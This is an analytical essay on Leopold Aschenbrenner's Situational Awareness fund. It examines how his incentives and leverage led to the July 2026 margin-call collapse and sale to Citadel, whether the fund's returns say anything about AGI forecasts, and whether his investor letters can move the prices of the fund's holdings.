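In *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?* (2009), Stavros Panageas and Mark Westerfield showed mathematically that a manager paid option-like fees will limit his risk if he expects to run the fund indefinitely. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk at all, because a big loss now puts all his later fees further out of reach. The urge to gamble comes from combining such fees with a fixed end date.

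Aschenbrenner forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, so he may expect few more years of ordinary fees. But if he still believes what he told Patel about the value of capital after AGI, going broke in 2026 would be about the worst financial outcome for him, and he should have been more careful with his own money than most managers are.

### Conviction or appetite for risk

By starting the fund, Aschenbrenner showed mainly that he expected clients to pay for his forecast. He contributed little of the early money, and if the fund had failed in its first year, he would have lost some savings and some reputation. Someone who thought AGI by 2027 was unlikely, but that rich investors would pay to bet on it, could have made the same decision. That person would have less reason to keep his fees in the fund, as Aschenbrenner does, because he could take them as cash instead of putting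 them at risk.

The size of a bet depends on appetite for risk as well as on belief. The Free Press describes Aschenbrenner as having gone "full Kelly", which it takes to mean seeking the highest possible return with no concern for losses. The formula behind the phrase, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, is more cautious. It gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For a bet at even odds with a probability p of winning, the stake is 2p − 1 of one's wealth, so a person who is 60% sure bets 20%. Many investors find this too risky and bet half as much. A half-Kelly investor who is 70% sure also bets 20%, so the size of a bet alone doesn't show how confident the investor is.

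The same problem arises with the fund's borrowing. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames conviction, which he argues the investment industry admires even though it leads managers into the concentrated, indebted positions that can ruin them (Knab 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). The option in the performance fee or a taste for danger would push a manager towards the same positions. 胡 reports that at least one of the fund's lenders had put it on a watch list because its holdings were so concentrated and volatile, and had asked for more collateral several times over the previous year. Either great confidence or recklessness might have led a manager to carry on regardless.

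Events after July help to separate Aschenbrenner's belief in his forecast from his appetite for risk. According to Dina, the fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and Aschenbrenner wrote in November that he would accept "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". In the same letter he predicted that superintelligence would arrive sooner than he had previously forecast. His stated confidence in AI had risen while the fund's borrowing fell to zero, partly because JPMorgan had withdrawn its credit. Anyone who judged his belief in the forecast by the fund's borrowing would have wrongly concluded that he was losing faith in it.

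## Whether the fund's gains and losses test the forecasts

Situational Awareness's gains and losses are not good evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a fund can make or lose money for many reasons besides its manager's forecast. When the fund was rising, admirers treated its returns as proof of foresight. The podcaster Tim Ferriss called Aschenbrenner "as close to clairvoyant as you could possibly be", according to The Free Press. After the fund lost 67% in July 2026, the stock commentator Payne (2026) wrote about him in *Payne's Perspective* under a headline that included the words "Dangerous Arrogance".

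### What a profit requires

An investor who bets on a forecast needs five things to go right. The forecast has to be correct, and share prices must not already reflect it. The companies he picks have to be the ones that benefit. The gain has to come while he still holds the position, and his lenders have to let him hold it until then.

Even if AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner predicted, an investor who believed him could still have lost money. He could have bought Micron shares at a price that already reflected the expectation of AGI, or owned shares in memory makers when new factories ended the memory chip shortage. He could also have bought call options that expired in 2026, before AGI arrived, or borrowed so much that one bad month wiped out his capital.

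If each of the five has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who is probably right can therefore expect to miss the profit about two times in three.

He can also profit when he is wrong. Suppose an observer gives AGI by 2027 a 30% chance. She thinks the fund has a 60% chance of making money if AGI is on its way, and a 50% chance if there is only a long data-centre boom. A profit should raise her estimate from 30% to 34%, and a loss should lower it to about 26%. A larger gap between the 60% and the 50% would mean a larger change in her estimate, but a large gap is hard to justify because AI suppliers' shares would do well in either case.

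### A 10% fall at four times leverage

The fund's results in July 2026 mostly tested its financing. For example, a fund with $100 of its own capital and leverage of 4 holds $400 of shares and owes $300. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360 and the debt is unchanged, so the fund's capital falls 40% to $60 and its leverage rises to 6. To get back to 4, it can hold only $240 of shares, so it has to sell $120, a third of the portfolio.

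The table repeats the step, with prices falling by another 10% each time.

| Total fall in share prices | Shares held before selling | Capital left | Sale needed to return to leverage of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $400 | $100 | none |
| 10% | $360 | $60 | $120 |
| 19% | $216 | $36 | $72 |
| 27% | $130 | $22 | $43 |

A fund that refused to sell would lose everything in a 25% fall. Selling lets the fund survive but makes its losses permanent. If prices returned to their starting level after the last sale in the table, the fund would have about $54. An investor who held the same shares and had the same opinion of them, but had borrowed nothing, would have $100 again.

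The table makes the leveraged fund's results look better than they would be, because it ignores the effect of the fund's own sales on prices. At leverage of 4, the fund loses another 4% of its remaining capital with each further 1% fall in prices.

### July 2026

AI shares had already risen a long way by the summer. South Korea's main share index, which includes the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, more than doubled in the year to 22 June. The newsletter bitfinance, a weaker source than the newspapers, reported in *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* that Situational Awareness was an anchor investor in SK Hynix's $27 billion US listing on 10 July.

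Then traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Roytburg reports that SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30% and that semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) gives July falls of 27% to 54% for Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave.

Aschenbrenner had also shorted software companies, including Salesforce, Intuit and Adobe, because he expected AI to take their business. According to The Free Press, those shares rose by about as much as his AI shares fell, so the shorts added to the fund's losses instead of reducing them. For example, a fund with $100 in AI shares and a $50 software short would lose $45 if both moved 30% against it, $15 more than without the short.

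The put options on chip shares were also a poor hedge, according to SpotGamma. Shares in smaller data-centre firms fell two to four times as much as shares in the large chip companies the puts covered, so each dollar of puts offset only part of the loss on a dollar of shares. But SpotGamma relied on the puts listed in the fund's March filing, which Aschenbrenner could have sold by July.

The fund had been looking for more lenders even as some of its positions reached record highs. Barclays turned it away because the portfolio depended so heavily on one sector, according to NDTV's syndicated account, *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*.

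**Friday 24 July.** Aschenbrenner told investors about the 439% gain and invited them to add money by 1 August.

On Monday 27 and Tuesday 28 July, the banks were demanding more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise cash. A handful of firms received calls asking whether they could take a large part of the portfolio at once. Among those that considered it were Millennium, a hedge fund, and Jane Street, already an investor in the fund.

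Other traders had worked out what the fund owned and were shorting those stocks. John Pfeffer, who had invested in the fund from the start, said of Aschenbrenner, "It felt like he was being hunted." Shorting a stock is fairly safe when another investor has to sell it, because the forced sales will lower the price. The fund was easy to target because it held large stakes in small companies. At the end of March it had owned 8.2% of Core Scientific and between 4% and 5% each of Applied Digital, CleanSpark and WhiteFiber, and these holdings were public.

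On Wednesday 29 July, AI shares dropped again, and the fund tried to sell part of its stake in Anthropic. Dina, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, writes that a caller asked David Mann, whose family office owned Anthropic shares, whether he would buy some of the fund's Anthropic shares overnight. Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell." The fund also approached the venture firm Sequoia, the investment firms Greenoaks and XN, and Michael Dell's family office. A group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia worked through the night on a purchase.

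They did not know that the fund was also negotiating a different sale. Citadel had heard about the trouble and called Aschenbrenner, who eventually spoke to Ken Griffin. The Collison brothers spent hours at the fund's offices while the talks went on past midnight.

On Thursday 30 July, Citadel agreed to buy the listed portfolio just before the market opened, at more than 10% below the market price. The fund paid off its lenders and pulled out of the Anthropic sale. That evening Aschenbrenner wrote to investors, "We let you down this month." He took full responsibility, but also blamed short sellers and compared the episode to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability."

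The comparison to a bank run is partly right. Even a sound bank can fail if depositors pull out because they expect others to. Something similar happened here, since every trader who expected forced sales had a reason to sell first. But Aschenbrenner chose how much to borrow, while a bank can hardly avoid having depositors.

Some of his supporters went further and accused Citadel of engineering the collapse. Citadel had published a forecast that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. In *A Story as Old as Time*, the blogger cpirrong (2026) rejects the accusation because the fund was already in trouble, the forecast turned out to be wrong, and shares fell after the Fed left rates alone.

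### Reconciling the reports

Press accounts agree that the fund borrowed heavily, but they differ on how much. SpotGamma and Roytburg both give leverage of up to 4x. NDTV reports that some banks offered to lend four to five times the fund's capital, but the fund may have borrowed less than it was offered.

*The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) cites the New York Times's estimate that the fund peaked at more than $30 billion, plus tens of billions in loans. This agrees with the estimate from the fund's returns. The loss provides another rough check, since losing $20 billion on positions that moved 30% the wrong way would have required about $67 billion in positions, counting longs and shorts together.

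That is 2.2 times the fund's $30 billion of capital. But about $5 billion of the capital was in Anthropic shares, which no bank would lend against. Leverage on the other $25 billion was about 2.7, and it must have been higher at the start of the month if the fund was selling as prices fell. Leverage of 3 to 4 is therefore believable for the listed portfolio in early July. It can't have applied to the whole fund all month, because a fund with leverage of 4 would lose 120% of its capital in a 30% fall.

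Varma's *Trading 000* cites the Financial Times's estimate that the portfolio Citadel bought was worth roughly $16 billion, while SpotGamma's headline puts it at $20 billion. Some reports say Citadel bought all of the listed portfolio and others say it bought most of it, but the difference is probably small. If the fund had around $67 billion of positions in early July, it had closed most of them before the overnight sale to Citadel, and that sale was only the end of the liquidation.

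CTech, citing Reuters, describes the 67% as the loss on a $16 billion public portfolio. That conflicts with the letter to investors, because if only part of the fund had lost 67%, the whole fund would have been up by more than the 80% Aschenbrenner reported.

The fund did not complete the sale of its Anthropic shares at a 20% discount. According to 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, the buyers had agreed late on Wednesday to pay $3.5 billion, and the fund withdrew on Thursday. The fund was lucky that it could still withdraw, because Anthropic's valuation had risen by about half by the time the company listed.

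### The rebound and the bystanders

By mid-afternoon on 30 July, Nebius was up 27%, Bloom Energy 26%, SanDisk 25% and CoreWeave 22%. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the forced sale came right before some of the shares bounced back. The rebound alone does not show that the fund needed only one more day.

But the sale probably caused much of the rebound. Steve Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributed the rally to the removal of a forced seller, which immediately improved the balance of supply and demand. SpotGamma found supporting evidence in Cipher Mining, which the fund had never reported owning but which belongs to the same group of volatile data-centre shares. Cipher rose 28%, while Nvidia rose only 2%. Nvidia would probably have risen more if investors had suddenly changed their minds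 about AI. There was also some real news, including record earnings at Bloom Energy and higher spending plans at Microsoft. But if Aschenbrenner had held on for another day, traders would still have been waiting for him to sell, and the shares would probably have risen less.

Citadel gained from the discount and then from the rebound, and it didn't need a view on AGI to do so. A buyer who pays $90 for shares priced at $100, for example, would make $32, or 36%, if the shares rose 22% in a day. By late August Citadel had made a large profit selling about 80% of what it bought, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026).

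Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the loss to the firm's investment in Situational Awareness and part to losing bets on Asian shares. The firm could absorb the loss because it had earned more than $40 billion in trading revenue so far that year.

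Jane Street also said that its stake in the fund was now flat for the year, although the fund was up about 80%, probably because Jane Street added money during 2026. An investor with $100 in the fund on 1 January would have had a $78 profit at the end of July. If the investor had added another $116 at the end of June, the July loss on that money would have cancelled the profit. A sophisticated investor can therefore earn nothing from the fund over a period in which its published return is excellent.

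The SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. Dina reports that the regulator asked about the timing of the fund's trades and the fund's communications with the banks about borrowing, and told the banks to preserve any information they hold on the firm. The SEC has not accused anyone of wrongdoing, and inquiries like this often end without action. A spokesman for the fund said it was normal for regulators to look closely at a prominent fund after a dramatic loss, and promised to cooperate fully.

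cpirrong asks why the banks lent so much against such a poorly diversified portfolio, a question that stands whatever the SEC finds. He compares the fund with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after making similarly concentrated bets with borrowed money. Archegos's banks agreed to sell its holdings slowly, but one broke the agreement and the rest rushed to sell too, and most of them lost heavily. In 2026 a single buyer took the fund's whole portfolio, so the banks had no reason to race each other to sell.

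*Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the fund was investing again within a week of the sale, with a $400 million bet.

### How much a correct forecaster should borrow

John Kelly's rule for sizing bets also has a version for shares. Over a long period, a leveraged portfolio grows at a rate of about

g = fm − f²v/2,

where f is leverage, m is the return the investor expects above the interest on cash, and v is the variance of the shares, meaning the square of their yearly volatility. The first term is the reward for borrowing. The second is there because losses do more damage than equal gains repair: a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss turns $100 into $75. Doubling the leverage doubles the reward and quadruples the damage.

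Growth is therefore highest when f = m/v, and it falls to zero at twice that leverage. Aaron Brown (2026), a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, applied the rule to an imaginary AI portfolio in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*. He assumed an edge of 40% a year over cash and volatility of 50%, and he considers these assumptions extremely optimistic. With m = 0.4 and v = 0.25, the best leverage is 1.6.

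The table applies the formula to other amounts of borrowing. The typical result is the median, which half of all such investors would beat. The average is much higher because a few very lucky investors pull it up.

| Leverage | Growth rate g | Typical result after a year | Average result after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | +32% | +49% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | +38% | +90% |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0% | +260% |
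| 4 | −0.4 | −33% | +395% |

The bottom row describes a forecaster who is right about everything. His shares return 40% a year more than cash, yet at leverage of 4 he typically loses a third of his money each year. His expected profit is very large, but it comes from a small number of cases in which he becomes extremely rich. If he keeps investing this way, he is almost certain to be ruined. At leverage of exactly 3.2, his wealth has no tendency to grow or shrink, but it will eventually fall below any minimum his lenders set.

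The formula assumes that the investor can trade continuously at market prices and that prices never jump. A margin call during a rout breaks both assumptions. The formula also assumes that he knows his edge. If he believes it is 40% and it is really 20%, the leverage of 1.6 that he calculates as optimal gives him zero growth.

A defender of Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that Brown's 40% is too low for someone who expects AGI by 2027. Leverage of 4 is optimal if the edge is 100% a year, and Aschenbrenner, who told Patel that correct pricing of AGI might return a hundredfold, could believe in an edge that large. This shows how a confident forecast can lead to dangerous borrowing. But the defense works only if the edge is that large every month, including months when other investors are losing faith, and someone can be sure that shares will rise tenfold by 2030 without knowing how they will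 move in a given month.

Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". On Brown's numbers, full Kelly would have meant leverage of 1.6. A listed portfolio with leverage of three or four was well above that.

Debt can force an investor to sell before events have had time to prove him right, a danger Aswath Damodaran calls "truncation risk", according to Knab. Earlier funds with correct forecasts have nearly been forced to sell too early. Brown and the investor Richard Dewey studied the people who bet on the subprime mortgage collapse, and found that foreseeing the crash was easier than holding the bets until it came. The famous short sellers paid for years to keep their bets open, and relied on the banks whose failure they were betting on. Michael Burry, whom *The Big Short* made famous, nearly had to close his trade because his investors revolted. If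 they had forced him to close it in 2006, his loss would not have been evidence that American mortgages were sound.

### What a 439% gain shows

The fund's earlier gain and its July loss are both weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. Brown calculated that his optimistic portfolio, at its best leverage of 1.6, would typically grow by 17% in six months. It would double in six months about once every three years and triple about once a decade. A gain of 439% would happen less than once a century. He concluded that the fund must have been lucky, and that people who bet too much and get lucky are far more common than brilliant investors.

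The table uses the same assumptions to separate the effects of skill and leverage more precisely. It gives the chance of gaining at least 439% in six months for three imaginary managers, all of whom hold shares with 50% volatility.

| Edge over cash | Leverage | Chance of gaining 439% or more in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 1.6 | 0.35% |
| 40% a year | 4 | 9% |
| none | 4 | 3% |

A manager with no edge who borrows heavily is about eight times as likely to report such a gain as one with an edge who borrows sensibly. Anyone who saw the 439% should therefore have concluded first that the fund was using a lot of leverage. The gain was also some evidence of an edge, because among managers at leverage of 4, it is about three times as likely for one with an edge as for one without. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability of an edge at about 75%.

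Those figures apply to a manager picked in advance, but newspapers pick which managers to cover after seeing their returns. If 100 funds with no edge made separate bets at leverage of 4, about three would gain at least 439% in any half-year, and newspapers would cover those three. This objection applies less to Aschenbrenner, because he was well known and had published his reasons before the fund had any returns. The fund had also roughly tripled investors' money in 2025, so its record did not depend on one lucky half-year.

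An investor can have an edge without having forecast AGI correctly. By June, Korean households had borrowed a record 38 trillion won, about $26 billion, to buy shares, concentrating on Samsung, SK Hynix and other memory companies. Brown describes their position as the same as the fund's "in different wrappers". They made money as the shares rose and got margin calls in the same week as Aschenbrenner. Nobody would take their spring gains as evidence that they had a good theory of superintelligence. Anyone who held SanDisk shares from March to June without borrowing made about 260%, whatever their reason for owning them.

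Aschenbrenner's defenders can also fairly ask critics to look at the whole record. Someone who put in $100 at the start of 2025 still had about $530 after the July loss. That remarkable result is better evidence of his skill than either the 439% or the 67% alone. But the record covers only 19 months of a rising market for AI shares, and much of what remained was a stake in one company that the fund could not easily sell.

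The fund's Anthropic shares are the most useful comparison for its listed shares. The same manager bought both on the basis of the same forecast, but the Anthropic shares were unaffected in July. Brown's explanation is that lenders won't accept private shares with transfer restrictions as collateral, so no bank could demand that the fund sell them. Banks could demand that it sell the listed shares. If July's losses had been evidence against Aschenbrenner's view of AI, the Anthropic shares should have been hurt too.

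### Checking the forecasts themselves

The Free Press judged that Aschenbrenner was right about AI arriving much sooner than most people expected, and The Decoder judged that the build-out he described is happening. Both did so while describing the fund's collapse, without relying on its returns. His essays made dated and fairly specific predictions, which readers can compare directly with events.

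*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* does this for electricity. Aschenbrenner had argued that natural gas was the only way to power the largest clusters in the United States, although the big cloud companies had made climate pledges that conflicted with using it. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for its planned 7.5-gigawatt Hyperion data centre. Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 partnered on 5 gigawatts in West Texas. Waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years, and developers were planning more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity nationwide.

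These facts support his forecast about power much more directly than a profit on Bloom Energy shares would, and the crash in July did not change any of them. They support the forecast of AGI by 2027 less strongly, because companies would also build gas plants for AI that was merely very useful. The test of that forecast is whether, by the end of 2027, AI systems can do most of what human experts do.

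## Whether the author's words move what the fund owns

An investor can profit from a wrong forecast if enough people believe it to raise the price of his shares before he sells. Readers would therefore have more reason to worry about Aschenbrenner's stake if his words could move the prices of the fund's holdings.

### Gurus who trade

Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) models how this could happen. A commentator has private but sometimes mistaken information about a share, talks about the share in public and also trades it. Readers don't know whether he is honest or an opportunist who will lie when it pays.

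In a simplified version with invented numbers, a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chances, so it trades at $50. The commentator has a tip that is right 70% of the time. Readers think there is an 80% chance that he passes it on honestly and a 20% chance that he reports the opposite. If he recommends the share, the chance that it is worth $100 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so the price rises to $62.

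Now suppose he is an opportunist and his tip is bad, so he knows the share is worth $30 on average. He recommends it, sells it short at $62 and expects to make $32. If he had told the truth, the price would have dropped to $38, and he would have expected to make $8 by selling short at that price.

When the share turns out to be worthless, his reputation suffers less than one might expect, because an honest commentator would also have been wrong 30% of the time. The chance that he is honest falls from 80% to

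(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

His next recommendation will still lift a $50 share to about $55, and one correct call will bring his reputation back to 80%. If honest tips were always right, a single wrong call would expose him permanently. In the full model, the opportunist sometimes tells the truth and readers allow for that, but he can still manipulate prices repeatedly without readers ever being sure whether he is honest. Benabou and Laroque concluded that when honesty is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders.

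Aschenbrenner's forecasts take much longer to check than a stock tip. A prediction of superintelligence in 2028 can't be proved wrong before the end of 2028, so until then a believer has little reason to trust him less. In other ways he fits the model poorly. He mostly argues from data that readers can look up, and nobody has shown that he traded against what he told them. The March 2026 filing, with its large puts on chip shares, looks a little like such trading, but the puts may have been a hedge.

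He wouldn't need to lie to profit from an audience, though. A commentator with a good tip that a $50 share is worth $70 can buy it, tell everyone the truth and sell at $62. Traders call this talking one's book. Readers lose nothing on average, because they pay less than the share is worth, but the commentator has a reason to speak only about what he owns.

### The morning of 18 May

The clearest evidence of a price effect comes from Monday 18 May 2026, the first trading day after the fund's March filing reached the SEC on Friday evening. Moadel (2026) recorded share prices that morning in *HIVE Digital Rockets 34%, T1 Energy Jumps 20% on Aschenbrenner Buzz*.

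| Company | Position in the March filing | Share price by mid-morning |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE Digital (bitcoin mining and AI computing) | new | +34% |
| T1 Energy | new | +20% |
| CleanSpark | larger than in December | almost unchanged |
| Riot Platforms | larger than in December | −2% |
| CoreWeave | larger than in December | −6% |
| Applied Digital | larger than in December | −8% |

The filing included both HIVE and T1 Energy. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog lists them as new names, and HIVE's executive chairman wrote on Interactive Brokers' website that the fund had disclosed nearly 3.4 million HIVE shares. Moadel doubted that the filing explained the two jumps, because he could not find either company among the confirmed purchases. But since both were in it, traders seem to have bid up the small companies they had just learned the fund owned and ignored those they already knew about.

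Economists test for such effects with an event study, which compares a share's move after news with the move they would have expected without it. Judged by the four older holdings, the expected move that morning was a fall of about 4%, and the two new holdings beat it by about 31 percentage points. A proper event study would use far more than six shares and follow them for days to see whether the gains lasted. The gains may also have had other causes, since both companies had reported strong sales and HIVE's shares usually move more than three times as much as the market. Bitcoin's price can't explain why a bitcoin miner jumped, however, because it had fallen since the previous Thursday.

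The fund hardly profited. HIVE rose by about 87 cents a share, a gain of $3 million on the fund's 3.4 million shares. The same morning, its stakes in CoreWeave and Applied Digital lost nearly $60 million combined, based on what they were worth in March.

Ordinary business news has moved the fund's holdings much more. Bloom Energy's shares rose almost 24% in one day that spring after the company expanded a fuel-cell deal with Oracle. The brokerage Webull valued the fund's stake at $2.21 billion after the jump, apparently without knowing that the fund had sold about a third of its shares by the end of March. Even the remaining two thirds would have gained nearly $300 million that day, about a hundred times the gain on HIVE.

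A famous investor's attention affects share prices most at small companies, where a few thousand excited buyers can move the price, but the fund usually holds too little in such companies to gain much. SharonAI is an exception. The fund's $441 million stake in SharonAI was its largest listed shareholding at the end of September 2026, and a jump like HIVE's would have been worth about $150 million.

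General enthusiasm about AI would have added little to the value of the fund's listed portfolio when it filed the March report. If every share on the form had risen by 10%, and each option had moved by half as much as the shares it covered, the fund would have gained about $30 million. It would have made $386 million on its shares and $68 million on its calls, and lost $423 million on its puts. The true figure depends on option terms that the form omits, and the fund's private stakes and foreign shares would also have gained. By the end of June, two memory-chip makers dominated the filing, and the same enthusiasm would have been very profitable.

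### Copying the trades

Some investors copy the fund systematically. Pablo Stafforini's guide *Situational Awareness LP* explains how to rebalance to each new filing on the day it comes out, and he sends an email alert when one appears. He offers this as an alternative for people who can't meet the fund's terms. He gives those terms as a $25 million minimum, a two-year lockup, two further years of gradual withdrawals and the standard fees of 2% and 20%, though the firm has not published its fees. Copiers can't see the options' prices or expiry dates, so Stafforini tests the strategy under several assumptions about them.

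Investors can also copy the fund with less effort through *Situational Awareness 13F*, a portfolio that the brokerage Public offers to small investors and promises will mirror the fund's filings every quarter. In May 2026 the portfolio's description still listed Intel, although by the end of March the fund had dropped its Intel calls and held puts on the company. An investor who followed that list would have bought Intel shares when the fund was positioned to profit from a fall in their price.

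Copiers help the fund if they push up the price of shares it already owns. But Aschenbrenner does not seem to be trying to attract them. Stafforini's records show that the fund submitted each of its first seven filings no more than three days before the 45-day deadline. A manager who wanted copiers to raise the price would file in the first week. Filing late suits a manager who is still buying and doesn't want others to buy the same shares.

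Copying the fund also goes wrong when it has already sold. The 14 August 2026 filing listed the SanDisk and Micron shares the fund held before the July crisis. Stafforini thought copiers should follow the filing anyway, because the fund had been forced to sell and had not changed its mind. Anyone who took that advice was buying while Citadel was selling most of the shares it had bought from the fund, so Citadel may have benefited more than Aschenbrenner.

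On the next trading day, 17 August, SanDisk rose 8% and Micron rose 5%. Investors copying the fund may have contributed, but Moadel (2026), in *SanDisk Rallies 8%, Western Digital Rises 6%, Micron Gains 5%*, credits a remark by Elon Musk about a shortage of memory. The two effects are hard to separate because both would have appeared on the same morning. If Musk's remark was the cause, a well-known person's comment about AI bottlenecks can move the share prices of even very large companies, at least for a day.

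Publicity has also hurt the fund, because its best-known holdings were the easiest for short sellers to attack in July.

### "Leopold says it's fine"

Goldman reports that during the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025, Aschenbrenner's opinion helped persuade a large technology fund not to sell. This is the best-known story about his influence on other investors. Situational Awareness was buying at the time, so it gained if others did not sell.

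One fund's decision to hold probably had little effect on prices in a fall that hit the whole sector. The story also comes from Duncan, who advises Situational Awareness. Still, it suggests that Aschenbrenner's opinion reaches professional investors by word of mouth. Some people worry more about this influence than about the essays, because readers can check an essay against a later filing, but a private remark to an analyst usually leaves no record.

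Aschenbrenner's advice was good in this case. Shares recovered, and the technology fund did better than if it had sold. But Benabou and Laroque's opportunist also gives good advice much of the time, to keep his audience, so we can't tell from this episode which type Aschenbrenner is.

### The letter of 24 July

In his letter of 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported the fund's 439% gain for the first half of the year and invited investors to add money by 1 August. Six days later the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel.

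Anyone who accepted the invitation may have avoided the fund's 67% loss in July, because funds normally take new money at the value on the day it comes in, and by 1 August the loss had already happened. But they would have been misled about what the fund held. They would have agreed to join a fund with an extraordinary record and a large portfolio of AI shares, and by the time their money was invested, the fund would have sold most of that portfolio.

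It is unclear how much the fund had already lost by 24 July. AI shares had been falling for much of the month, and the return he reported ran only to 30 June, so it was more than three weeks out of date when he sent it. Quarterly letters always lag like this, which usually matters little but matters a great deal at leverage of three or four times.

New money would also have helped the fund at that moment. An extra $1 billion in cash could have met margin calls, or bought $3 billion of shares at leverage of 3. Even if no outsider copies the fund's trades, Aschenbrenner's words can raise the price of what it owns by attracting investors' money, which the fund uses to buy more of the same shares. The effect would be strongest in companies in which it already owned a large stake, such as Core Scientific.

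None of this shows that he expected the crisis. If he had, selling shares on 24 July would have protected him better than a letter asking for money in August. More likely, he was overconfident and sent a routine letter at a very bad time.

### The letter of 24 November

The fund's next famous letter was much longer, at 167 pages, and far more people read it. It is partly a report on a terrible quarter and partly a sequel to the 2024 essays. Besides superintelligence in 2028 and $1 trillion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, Aschenbrenner expects a breakthrough in robotics late in 2027 comparable to ChatGPT's arrival. From 2028, AI would help design chips, and robots would help build data centres, so progress would no longer depend mainly on better algorithms.

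His evidence comes largely from inside the AI companies. According to 晓静, he reports that AI agents at Anthropic work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and that the company's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic used about 15% of its computing power to run Claude for its own staff. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to 凤凰网.

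He estimates that US share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress, while he expects about three years' worth in 2027. More than 400 companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US firms, could end up worth little.

The letter then describes the fund's investments. Anthropic is the largest private one, and he compares the leading AI labs to makers of jet engines, which can charge airlines high prices. He also names SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk in memory, Bloom Energy in power and Fluidstack in computing capacity. These investments closely fit the forecast, because if the labs do earn $1 trillion, they will need enormous amounts of memory, power and computing capacity, and the fund has invested in companies that sell all three.

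Dina (2026) reports in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* that he also expects Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. The fund had suspended short selling, so it had little obvious way to profit immediately from a fall in Nvidia's shares. This makes the pessimism in his letter more believable than his praise of Anthropic, although he hopes to short again one day.

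He admits that he assumed the curve behind the Claude forecast, which alerts readers to a limit of the evidence but not to his interests. The list of holdings is a much better guide to those. Fund letters usually also carry a legal notice that nothing in them is investment advice or an offer to sell, but a stranger can learn almost nothing from it about the writer's bias.

The disclosure reaches only people who read the letter. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter had been circulating among investors since Friday 27 November, and that a summary on X then spread widely over the weekend. A summary of a 167-page letter is likely to include the predicted date of superintelligence and leave out the investments. Faisal, however, warned his own readers that Aschenbrenner is "not a neutral observer" and mentioned the fund's loss in the same paragraph.

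**Was the letter meant for the public?** Aschenbrenner addressed it to existing investors, and nothing shows that he arranged the leak. But newspapers had already quoted his July letters, so he could hardly have been surprised when the Wall Street Journal reported on this one the next day. At 167 pages, it is also longer than most fund managers need to explain a quarter to their clients, so he may well have written it with a wider audience in mind. He was willing to say similar things publicly. ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*, which lists a New Yorker profile of him from about the same time, quotes his prediction that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life "still feels a little normal."

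The timing was also delicate, because Anthropic had priced its share offering only six days before the date on the letter. On a stake of about $5 billion, each 1% rise in Anthropic's shares is worth $50 million to the fund. But for the shares to rise 1%, investors would have to value the $1.5 trillion company at $15 billion more, and many of them had just read Anthropic's own accounts in the listing documents. A leaked letter from a fund with a few billion dollars would probably have done little to change their valuation.

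Kioxia's shares rose 21% in two days that week. Ehsan (2026), in *Kioxia Stock Has Soared 21% in Two Days*, attributes the rise to a test in which Nvidia used flash drives for work that normally needs a graphics chip's own memory. His article appeared on the morning of 27 November, before the summary went viral. A few of the fund's investors could have read the letter on the 24th and bought Kioxia, but Nvidia's test is a much better explanation. An analyst measuring the letter's effect would do better to start with prices on Monday 30 November, and would still have to separate it from the other AI news of that week.

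Musk joked on X that the fund should rename itself to say it lacked situational awareness. Hours later he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that timing is extremely important on an exponential curve with violent swings. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) described the letter as a summary of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have drifted apart.

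虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026) made the most useful criticism. It found strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but noted that most of the figures come from the companies themselves and that Aschenbrenner extends them into the future as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. He also values the work at the prices customers pay rather than at what it costs. Slow grid connections, limits on how many experiments a lab can run, and politics could all slow the growth he projects, since the white-collar workers he expects AI to replace are organised and vote.

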